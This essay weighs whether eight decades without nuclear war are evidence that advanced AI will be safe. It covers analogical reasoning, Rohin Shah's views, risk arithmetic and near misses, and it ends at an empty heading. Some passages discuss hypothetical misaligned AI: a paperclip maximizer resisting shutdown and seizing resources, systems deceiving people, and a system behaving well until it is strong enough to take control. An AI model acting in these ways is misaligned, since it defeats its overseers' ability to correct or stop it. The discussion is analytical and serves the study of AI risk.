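# Nuclear restraint as evidence about the safety of advanced AI

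## Nuclear restraint, misaligned AI and why people compare them

Humans have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and have not destroyed themselves with them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to pose a danger of similar size, and many of the people who build it say so. Some writers think the nuclear record gives reason to expect a good outcome with AI, because people were more careful with nuclear weapons than prominent observers had predicted. Others attribute much of this record to luck and worry about AI all the more. Whether the record is reassuring about AI depends largely on why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and on whether the same causes apply when the danger comes from a machine that does something its makers never wanted.

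### Four things that "nuclear restraint" can mean

Nuclear restraint, in the sense most relevant to AI, means that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and it includes the choices behind that record. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that month. A speaker in *The AI Trilemma*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, pointed out that this happened while the United States had an atomic monopoly, and that nobody used the bomb once other countries had it and using it had become riskier. That is true, but the United States also dropped no atomic bombs in the remaining four years of its monopoly, so fear of retaliation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Scholars also describe a nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using such weapons is unacceptable whatever the military case for it. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, counts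 the taboo among the parts of the nuclear order that remain intact.

Separately, no nuclear war has started by mistake. A faulty radar or a misread exercise could in principle set off an exchange that no leader had planned. There have been near misses, events that could have led to nuclear use or a nuclear detonation but did not.

People also use the phrase for the limited spread of nuclear weapons. Few states have built them, and most have promised not to by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Williams lists the treaty as intact too, but it is under strain. In spring 2026, its review conference failed to reach consensus for the third time in a row, ostensibly over language about Iran.

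Negotiated limits, the agreements in which nuclear states cap or cut their own arsenals, are in the worst condition. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes the United States, China and Russia as seeking to modernize their forces, partly by deploying more strategic weapons and "more usable" tactical ones for regional wars. Williams adds that states have repeatedly given up weapons they no longer needed but "have almost never disarmed weapons they still valued," which should concern anyone who puts much weight on disarmament.

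So humanity may have shown restraint in using nuclear weapons but not in how many it built. For AI, the absence of nuclear use and accidental nuclear war matters most, because the fear is that a person or an AI system will cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by mistake. The spread of nuclear weapons and the treaties that limit them are more relevant to how governments could control AI if they chose to. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons from nuclear verification for that purpose.

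### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* is Bergal's 2019 report on an interview with Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley. In the discussion under the post, Shah described the problem as a conflict between an AI system trying to accomplish some goal X and humans who want some other goal Y. His standard example was the paperclip maximizer.

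Suppose a company that wants a well-run factory gives a very capable system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system has no reason to stop when there are more paperclips than anyone can use, and it has a reason to acquire more steel, electricity and money, because they let it make more. It also has a reason to prevent the company from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. The system isn't malfunctioning and bears no one ill will, but it is pursuing its goal further than anyone wanted.

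The example is simplified and isn't meant as a literal prediction, but it separates misalignment from misuse, in which a person deliberately turns an AI system to harmful ends. Many people who compare AI with nuclear weapons have misuse in mind. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, for instance, places the harm after a model's release, when individuals use it for malicious purposes such as biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure. A hostile government with a nuclear bomb is a fairly close parallel to this kind of misuse, but a much weaker one to misalignment, because a bomb has no goals that could be misaligned.

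### Deterrence, accident risk and tail risk

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would cost the attacker more than it gains. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, call it central to the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never entered into total war: whichever attacked first could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can.)

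Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the situation in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates its influence on the great powers to the late 1950s and says it requires each side's weapons to be able to survive a first strike. If they cannot, the threat of retaliation is empty. Military planners have long considered how a counterforce attack, a strike on the enemy's nuclear forces, could remove its ability to retaliate. MAD therefore depends on where the missiles are and how well they are hidden or hardened, as well as on fear.

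Accident risk is the risk of harm that nobody intended, as opposed to the deliberate use of a weapon. Examples include a warhead that goes off in a fire at its base and a war that begins with a false alarm. Misaligned AI is also an accident risk, because although the system pursues a goal, none of the people responsible for it intended the result. Threats work poorly against accidents, since they can at most make people more careful. People do sometimes learn from accidents, though. A warning event is a limited, survivable AI disaster or incident that could make people take a larger danger seriously.

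A tail risk is a very bad outcome with a low probability, at the far end of the range of possible outcomes. Most homeowners, for example, never have a house fire, but they insure against one because the loss would ruin them. A few years without a fire do not show that the premium was wasted. People disagree about whether a catastrophe from AI is a tail risk or much more likely than that.

### How the comparison entered the debate about AI

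Bill Gates compared AI to nuclear technology in 2019, calling them rare cases of technologies "that are both promising and dangerous." AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* quotes his remark to disagree with it.

AI safety researchers had more specific exchanges on online forums in 2019. Shah had put the chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention at about 90 percent, largely because he expected development to be gradual and researchers to correct problems as they came up. He did not base this estimate on the nuclear record, and he thought the popular comparison with MAD was poor because a state can fire a nuclear weapon without the weapon itself harming that state, whereas anyone who deploys a dangerous AI system is among its victims. A reader replied that MAD is about shared destruction too. Other participants argued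 that people raced to build the bomb despite its dangers, so they would probably race to build AI. Shah suggested that a reactor accident like Chernobyl might be a better comparison than a weapon.

The comparison reached a much larger public in May 2023, when hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, as it should with the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no judgment of how well people have handled the nuclear risk, so signatories could disagree about that.

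Others soon took the comparison further. Elon Musk called the risk from AI "significantly higher" than the risk from nuclear weapons, and the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the commission that regulates nuclear plants in the United States. He and others at OpenAI have also argued for an international regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (AI Frontiers). Objections came quickly too. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that talk of a sudden, total disaster could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous. It suggested instead comparing AI to nuclear winter, the collapse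 of climate and harvests that could follow a nuclear war, because AI seemed likelier to do its damage through slow, complex disruptions of global systems.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about governing AI. These works compare AI to nuclear technology because both can bring great benefit and great harm, the harm could reach whole societies, and the competition over AI resembles the Cold War arms race. Critics cite large differences. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about its risks far more than about what a hydrogen bomb does to a city.

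Hatz argues that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity between the two cases. The comparison supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This seems right as a defense of nuclear history as a source of ideas, but it does not help someone who wants a forecast. The differences matter to a person who expects AI to go well because nuclear weapons have gone well, since that inference requires the two cases to be alike in whatever produced the good result.

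In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, published in the autumn, Kluth (2026) argued that Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons holds lessons for understanding the threat from AI. Eight days later, Gibbons judged that the nuclear analogy had "won out" over more than fifty rivals, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Her evidence came largely from Washington. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to acquire advanced AI modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025, the Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons thinks such talk is steering policy off course, but she sees one merit in the analogy, which is that it draws attention to how much can depend on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an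 AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions.

In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an October podcast episode, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discussed why AI's leading figures so often compare it to nuclear weapons. They also discussed what eight decades of nuclear governance, including the non-use of nuclear weapons, can and cannot teach. They argued that governing AI domestically before aiming for international frameworks is the harder and more urgent work.

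### Reassurance and alarm

People draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Mueller (2026), a political scientist, uses it to reassure readers in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, which collects failed predictions of doom. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most prominent scholars of international relations, declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could be done to stop it. That war never happened, and the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller takes this to support a line from a *New York Times* editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to."

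The last four words of that line matter because nuclear history can show that restraint is possible, but not whether people will choose it for AI, or do so in time. Morgenthau's prediction also differs from the ones Mueller criticizes. Morgenthau was certain, so the passing years proved him wrong. Current warnings, as Mueller reports them, give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. He complains that if everyone is still alive at the end of it, the alarmists will be able to claim that they were 90 percent right. He means this as a jibe, but a 10 percent forecast does imply that humanity will survive nine times in ten, so survival would not prove it wrong.

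Shah's estimate also left a 10 percent chance of disaster, and Bergal presented it as unusually optimistic. The two figures measure slightly different things, since Shah set no ten-year limit and was speaking only of AI systems that work against humans in pursuit of their own goals. He also warned readers not to take the number too seriously. Even so, people worried about AI saw a risk of about one in ten as optimistic, while Mueller saw it as exaggerated, which suggests that they disagree partly about how much a one-in-ten chance of disaster should worry anyone.

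In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British Defence Secretary Des Browne credits the avoidance of nuclear disaster to statecraft, but also to luck and "occasionally the narrowest of margins." He sees no reason to assume the same luck with a technology beyond human control. He describes a nuclear weapon as "an instrument rather than an agent," since it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown. He expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans in every domain, to be able to do all three.

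Mueller and Browne agree that there has been no nuclear war but disagree about why, and the causes determine how much reassurance its absence offers about AI. The argument for reassurance has two versions. The developer version is that people were careful with nuclear weapons, so AI developers will be careful with dangerous AI. The system version is that humans who could have caused a catastrophe held back, so capable AI systems would hold back too. Critics of either version need to identify a relevant difference between the two cases, meaning one that removes or weakens a cause of the restraint. For example, if states held back because they feared retaliation, and an AI accident leaves nobody to retaliate against, that difference is relevant. The fact that a bomb is metal and an AI system is software is relevant only if it changes somebody's reasons for holding back.

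## The argument from nuclear restraint to safe AI

Writers who cite the nuclear record as good news usually don't make a forecast. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear catastrophe through dialogue, and that the United States and China can avert the worst outcomes from AI in the same way. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes nuclear arms control as the most extensive record of hostile superpowers building trust and verifying each other's promises, while granting that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly. Both papers make claims about what rivals can do, but taking comfort from the record requires a conclusion about what people or AI systems will do, and that conclusion needs more premises than it first appears to.

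### The developer version

Written out in full, the argument about developers goes like this:

1. Since August 1945, some people have been able to start a nuclear war, and none has.
2. The main reason is that they and their institutions were careful.
3. AI developers will recognize the danger of misaligned AI, and they will have similar reasons to be careful and similar freedom to act on them.
4. So AI developers will be careful.
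5. Careful developers can keep misaligned AI from causing a catastrophe.
6. So misaligned AI will not cause a catastrophe.

The claim that care is enough tends to go unstated, perhaps because it is nearly true of a deliberate nuclear attack. A president who decides against a launch has prevented that launch, although engineers had to prevent accidental detonations, which no one could simply choose against. An AI developer can sincerely decide to be careful, test a system for months and still be wrong about what it will do. The argument could therefore fail even if every developer were as cautious as possible.

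The relevant evidence is about people and institutions: how governments behaved in crises, how engineers handled dangerous machinery, and what AI companies do when a safety test threatens a launch date. Some of it already points to differences between the nuclear and AI cases. Klyman and Piliero note that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Most of the people who would have to be careful therefore work for businesses that have to consider investors and competitors.

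### The system version

The argument about AI systems puts the machine in the position of the president and not of the bomb:

1. Humans who could have caused a nuclear catastrophe held back.
2. They held back because of something that any capable agent would share, such as an understanding that the catastrophe would not serve its own aims.
3. Capable AI systems will share it, and it will weigh as heavily with them.
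4. So capable AI systems will hold back.

Archives and memoirs can help show why leaders held back from using nuclear weapons, but not whether a machine would have the same motives, because that depends on what its training produces. If the leaders acted from fear of death or horror at killing, a machine might have nothing comparable.

Grace (2022) made a similar argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, although she did not draw on nuclear weapons. She applied the standard argument that powerful AI systems would destroy humanity to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from those of humanity and can do far more than any individual. Corporations cause real problems but have not destroyed the world, so Grace concluded that the standard argument proves too much. She anticipated the reply that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them, and answered that this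 difference should then be an explicit premise of the case for danger from AI. She also pointed out that for most goals, taking over the world would take far too much effort to be worth attempting, and that even very bad people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest.

Grace thought that incentives would probably restrain a narrower range of motives in more capable creatures. Overall, she considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but could not see how anyone would conclude it was overwhelmingly likely. The corporate example has one advantage over the nuclear one, since a corporation is not a human being, but it is still largely evidence about humans because every corporate decision so far has passed through people who would also have died in the catastrophe.

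An optimist needs only one of the two versions to be right. If AI systems would hold back by themselves, careless developers matter less, at least for risks from misalignment. If developers are careful enough, they can catch the systems that would not hold back. But evidence for one version does little to support the other, and both can fail at once, because a system that conceals its faults makes even careful developers less effective.

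### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Both versions are arguments by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives their general form: a familiar case resembles a new one in some known respects and has another feature, so the new case plausibly has that feature too. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

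Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument, because many resemblances are irrelevant. Klyman and Piliero's table lists ten things that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that are true only of AI, so a count would end in a draw. Achinstein, a philosopher of science, observed that "has the same color as" among swans works logically just like "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same color often live in groups, but we can't infer from this logical similarity that congruent line segments do too.

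Most of the ten resemblances in the table are similarly weak grounds for reassurance. Both technologies pose catastrophic risks, have military uses, set off arms races and can lead to miscalculation, all of which are reasons to expect trouble. Only one entry, that both can cause mutual assured destruction, could readily explain why anyone held back, and Shah denies that this applies to AI accidents.

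In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished between horizontal and vertical relations in analogies. Horizontal relations are resemblances between two cases, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations hold within a single case, and for Hesse they must be causal. On her account, an analogy supports a conclusion only if the shared features are causally connected to the inferred feature, and only if nobody has shown that the new case lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the familiar one. For example, physicists once modeled heat conduction on fluid flow. Hesse held that this model became unacceptable when they discovered that the total amount of heat can change, because a constant amount of fluid was central to the theory of fluid flow.

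Bartha (2010) relaxed the requirement for a causal link. He asked for a clear connection in the familiar case, such as a mathematical proof or a strong correlation, between the shared features and the inferred one, and for no critical difference that would stop that connection from holding in the new case. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal, but he wanted to test the prediction by experiment. Nobody can safely do that with an AI catastrophe, and there is only one nuclear age from which to draw a correlation, so it is hard to see what could replace knowledge of the causes.

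Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks that each one's strength depends on facts about the particular case. That is a fair warning against treating Hesse's conditions as a formula. On either view, judging the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI requires finding out why nobody used the weapons and whether those reasons apply to AI.

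Hatz describes an analysis that does this for a related question, whether the major powers could reach an agreement on AI. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) compared the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a relative success, with the Baruch Plan, a 1940s American proposal for international control that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argued that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They therefore thought a similar agreement on AI was unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean for AI. Whether or not they are right about the treaty, they identified what made it possible and then looked for a counterpart in AI.

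According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling the conclusion of an analogy plausible can mean that it deserves serious investigation or that it has some degree of probability. The nuclear record easily makes it worth investigating whether rivals could restrain AI. Using the record to estimate the probability that they will requires knowing a good deal about the causes of restraint.

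### Clouds and rain

Shah gave a simple test of this kind in the discussion under Bergal's 2019 post. Suppose X caused Y, and Y would not have happened without it. Shah thought it reasonable, if one knows nothing else, to argue from Y that its counterpart Y′ will probably happen now. But if the counterpart of X is missing from the new case, Y is almost no evidence for Y′. For example, one might expect rain today because it rained yesterday, but should stop expecting it on learning that yesterday was cloudy and today is sunny.

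Shah was responding to a pessimistic reader, who had suggested that the history of mutual assured destruction shows that countries will sometimes run terrible risks for strategic reasons, and so might do the same with AI. Shah replied that states adopted those strategies because of conditions that are absent from an AI accident. This reasoning is equally a problem for optimists if fear of retaliation was all that held leaders back, because that fear would also be absent from an AI accident.

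If a cause of nuclear restraint is missing from the AI case, the damage to the inference depends on how necessary that cause was. Shah's "no Y without X" treats the cause as strictly necessary, but nuclear restraint may have had several causes that could partly substitute for one another. Fear of nuclear retaliation, for instance, cannot have been necessary during the American monopoly. If a cause was helpful but not necessary, its absence from the AI case weakens the inference without destroying it.

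Some differences strengthen an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument from microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes to the possibility of simple life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and in that respect less like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for Mars then than now, because cold is an obstacle to life. Similarly, if nuclear states held back despite a strong wish to defeat an enemy, and AI developers have less of that wish, the difference strengthens the argument for safe AI.

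A failed analogy also does not show that AI will go badly. AI developers may have reasons to be careful that are unrelated to the Cold War, and Shah thought they did.

### Shah's reasons for optimism

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* is the transcript of the August 2019 interview that Bergal reported on. According to its summary, Shah's 90 percent estimate is specifically for avoiding human extinction and assumes no further intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-term future.

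The reason Shah gave the most weight was gradual progress. If AI systems improve step by step, they are likely to fail in limited ways before they can fail in ways that kill everyone, and researchers can learn from the limited failures. Shah expected researchers to solve the underlying problems rather than just patch the symptoms and redeploy. He gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah considered right because the benefits outweighed the harm. That may well be so, but the example also shows that a known fault does not necessarily stop deployment. Developers would have to recognize when a fault was dangerous.

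Much therefore depends on having time to notice. Shah said that if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70 percent or more. He also expected institutions to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He called his other reasons sketchier. More capable systems might come to use the same concepts as humans, which would make them easier to understand. And many arguments for danger assume a powerful intelligence with a separate goal plugged in, whereas the systems he knew looked more like collections of learned habits.

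In the online discussion he said that important decisions tend to involve many people with many perspectives, which he thought usually led to high risk-aversion. He also mentioned that nobody had released smallpox. That remark is the closest he came to the developer version, since it treats one avoided catastrophe as a sign that people will avoid another. He put the risk at about 1 in 20 after allowing for the efforts of longtermists, then added about four percentage points because he had become more pessimistic about sudden jumps in capability.

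Shah is thus a poor representative of the argument from nuclear restraint. He rejected the comparison with MAD, and his main reasons do not depend on nuclear history. He did say that historical case studies of how people had dealt with new technologies could change his mind about whether AI researchers would handle problems as they arose. Nuclear history would be one of many such cases.

### One mistaken person in charge

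A colleague identified in the discussion as DF thought that people would see AI systems deceiving them early on but might wrongly believe they had fixed the problem. Shah answered that after a few failures people would at least know to expect more of them. DF replied that this might not help much if the AI was also getting smarter. DF added that only one person had to be wrong and deploy the system, which was especially worrying if a real repair took much longer than a partial one.

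Shah doubted that a single person could easily deploy such a system, given the computing power it would take. DF explained that "one person" meant one person in charge of a big team. Shah replied that shareholders, governments, laws, public opinion and the rest of the team constrain people in that position. He said there would be few such people, none of them terrorists, and that others could try to persuade each one individually. He added that there is rarely just one person, because someone has to supply the money and someone else the technical knowledge. DF still did not find the scenario unlikely. Shah agreed that he had not ruled it out, and guessed that the two of them might not disagree much.

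Suppose, for illustration, that ten organizations can each build a dangerous system, and that each has a 2 percent chance of deploying one that it wrongly believes is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one organization does this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. With three organizations, it is about 6 percent. So Shah is right that it helps if few people can make the mistake, and DF is right that a group of mostly careful developers can still produce a disaster.

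Shah's constraints also seem better at preventing recklessness than error. Shareholders and governments can punish a chief executive who knowingly risks everyone's lives, but they have little reason to object if they and the executive all mistakenly believe that the repair worked. The rest of the team is more likely to catch the error, because some of its members can examine the repair themselves.

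### Shah's position in 2026

By 2026 Shah was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. Speaking only for himself, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He did think the arguments made it plausible and justified a lot of work on preventing it.

One of these arguments is that flawed feedback will accidentally train AI systems to deceive people. Shah agreed that this could easily happen. But he expected companies to train systems on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, which should mainly teach a system to cheat its way to a high score within that time. A plan to take over the world requires a much longer-term goal. He granted that deceptive habits might carry over from short tasks to long ones, but said one should not predict this by default.

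He still expected to see many problems in advance, but added that AI systems will at some point become strong enough to take control, and safety methods have to work both before and after that point. A system able to tell roughly where that point was could behave well until it had passed it. His optimism in 2019 rested mainly on correcting failures as they appear, which is of limited use against a failure that first appears after that point.

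Shah said, when asked, that the good behavior of current models did not particularly reassure him. He had originally worried about superhuman systems whose arguments people would struggle to follow, or whose reasoning would be too alien to monitor. He thought current systems were not like that, so success in aligning them was not much evidence about how the later problems would go. This fits his own test from 2019. If alignment methods work today because people can check what a system is doing, and people will be unable to check a superhuman system, then today's success depends on a condition that will no longer hold. The argument from nuclear restraint to the safety of AI systems themselves has the same problem in a worse form, because its evidence comes from leaders who had the power to cause a catastrophe but were not AI systems.

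Shah also acknowledged limits on what careful people inside a company can do. His team only advises, and if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagreed with its recommendation, Pichai's decision would stand. Shah considered this healthier than a veto, and said he could take a concern to more senior managers, who could recommend against a launch. But he said that a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, because changing one part of a model has unexpected effects on others, and that outsiders would do best to think of AI companies as apathetic. He put little trust in public commitments, since companies can drop them. He preferred outside auditors with enough access and time to study the details, which would add to the constraints he had listed for DF, but he was unsure whether this was achievable in the current political climate.

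## How much eight decades without nuclear war prove

The developer version depends on the claim that people were careful with nuclear weapons, and the main evidence for that claim is that there has been no nuclear war. But reckless people can also avoid a war by luck. The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on how unlikely eight decades without nuclear war would have been if the danger had been high.

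### The survival arithmetic

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, ending the American monopoly 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in every year, regardless of earlier years, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. The chance that someone who lives for 80 years will see a nuclear war is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war within 80 years |
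|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 79% | 21% |
| 1% | 46% | 55% |
| 3% | 10% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.03% | over 99.9% |

Eight decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against a very high annual risk. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long would be about 1 in 3,300. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, has studied the failure of deterrence since the 1980s. His *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* counts only the roughly 60 years of mutual assured destruction, and still finds less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting through them at that rate.

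The record is much weaker evidence about the lower figures that people now argue over. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 93 percent at an annual risk of 0.1 percent and 46 percent at 1 percent, so the record favors 0.1 percent by only about two to one. Someone who started out thinking 1 percent four times as likely as 0.1 percent should still think it twice as likely. The record would favor 0.1 percent by ten to one only after about 254 years without nuclear war, in 2203.

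Annual risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent imply very different chances of nuclear war over a lifetime. In *An existential discussion*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) debate whether it helps to put numbers on the risk. Hellman thinks it does. At 1 percent a year, a child born today is more likely than not to see a nuclear war in their lifetime, and even at 0.1 percent the chance is nearly 10 percent. Cerf replies that numbers confuse many people and are easy to twist, and he thinks the many cases in which luck averted nuclear use are reason enough to reduce the risk.

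### Estimates of the annual risk

Hellman first tried to estimate the risk by breaking it into smaller steps, as engineers do for nuclear reactors. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes this estimate, which covers only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. He put the rate of events that could start such a crisis at 6 percent a year, the chance that one becomes a major crisis at 33 percent, and the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of nuclear use each year. Hellman's estimate for full-scale war by this route was 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which implies a 10 to 50 percent chance that the first use of a nuclear weapon leads to full-scale war. The decades without nuclear war can be used to test the final product but not the later steps, which are judgments about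 crises that have hardly ever happened.

He now prefers a rougher method. He considers 10 percent a year too high, because the world has survived, and 0.1 percent too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves about 1 percent, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent. The survival record supports his upper limit but not his lower one, since it favors 0.1 percent over 1 percent. He bases the lower limit on the crises he expects in 1,000 years, about ten as serious as the Cuban one and 100 lesser ones. If he is right, an annual risk of 0.1 percent would require each Cuba-sized crisis to have at most about a 10 percent chance of ending in war, even if nothing else ever started one. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk in 1962 at one in 100, well below that limit, but Kennedy's own estimate was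 much higher and exceeded it.

Other estimates are somewhat lower. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* puts the risk at around 0.38 percent a year, based on history, expert opinion and forecasts. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, told 80,000 Hours in 2018 about a calculation that uses only the number of years without nuclear war. It starts by treating every annual risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusts after each year without war. Sandberg said the result was between 0.1 and 1 percent. After 77 years, the method yields a median of about 0.9 percent and an average of about 1.3 percent, so the low end of his range seems to need other evidence. The starting assumption is also strange, because it implies that someone in 1949 should have expected a 50 percent chance of nuclear war each year. Giving small risks more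 weight at the start would produce a lower figure.

All these calculations treat the risk as constant, but it has surely varied. In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls that in 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty." Nye objects to treating the years as independent coin flips. He argues that war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis frightened people. He also cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth each year after, the total risk over all time is only about 5 percent.

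Nye's objection matters more for the future than for the past. The record tests the total risk since 1949, however it was spread over the years. If 1962 alone carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and every other year was almost safe, the world still had a 67 percent chance of avoiding one, and the outlook today could be good. But risk can also rise. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the period before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the war itself to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, those rates are about 1 and 17 percent a year. Even at the higher rate, three years would more likely than not pass without a nuclear war, so a few years without one are only weak evidence against his estimate.

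### Near misses

Near misses could help because they show what happened when war was closest. The best-documented one took place on October 27, 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis. American ships hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo.

In the best-known version, told by an officer named Vadim Orlov, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo while the submarine was still submerged, and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, talked him out of it. Later testimony describes a second scare. According to Peace News, which draws on Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*, the submarine surfaced at night and an American plane flew over it with a searchlight, firing tracer bullets. Savitsky thought he was under attack and again called for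 the torpedo. The signals officer got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw an American destroyer flashing an apology and told Savitsky to stop.

Accounts differ on how close the submarine came to firing the torpedo. Peace News says preparations for firing had begun. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, Savitsky could not get down the stairway quickly, and his order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The four men whose accounts confirm the order did not witness the exchange on the tower, and one of them commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov did witness it, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he described an attack only as something the captain could have ordered, and left out his own part. The commanders' report to Moscow did not mention the incident, and the Russian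 files were still closed in 2022. Savitsky fairly clearly wanted the torpedo ready, but it is much less clear that he would have fired it. Peace News says he needed the consent of two other officers to fire.

On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Hellman quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that the only remaining control on these weapons was the discipline of the individual pilots. The Soviet fighters never reached the American planes, so that discipline was never tested. Even if they had, a pilot would have had to choose to fire, and one small nuclear explosion in the air might not have led to a general war.

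On September 26, 1983, Soviet warning systems reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to confirm it, but he decided it was a false alarm. By his later account, the system showed only five missiles, far too few for a real first strike. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that confirming the attack would most likely have triggered retaliation. That is a guess, because Petrov could only pass on a warning, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

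Two other famous incidents seem to have been further from war. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, in one case because a switch stayed in its safe position. An explosion would have been a terrible accident, but an American bomb exploding on American soil need not have started a war. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm ended when the rocket headed away from Russia. A single rocket, at a time of fairly good relations with the West, would have been poor grounds for a nuclear attack.

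The known close calls are probably an undercount. A commenter under *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* noticed that, of ten close calls, six involved mainly the United States, three mainly the Soviet Union or Russia, one both countries, and none the seven other nuclear states, and thought this had more to do with secrecy than with safety. American files generally open after 25 years, and Sagan, who searched them, believed he had found only a small fraction of the incidents. Another commenter disputed the title's claim that the danger is falling. Warning systems may be more reliable, but they are also more complex, and China's adoption of launch on warning, a policy of firing before incoming missiles land, means one more country could launch in response to a false alarm.

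### Safeguards or luck

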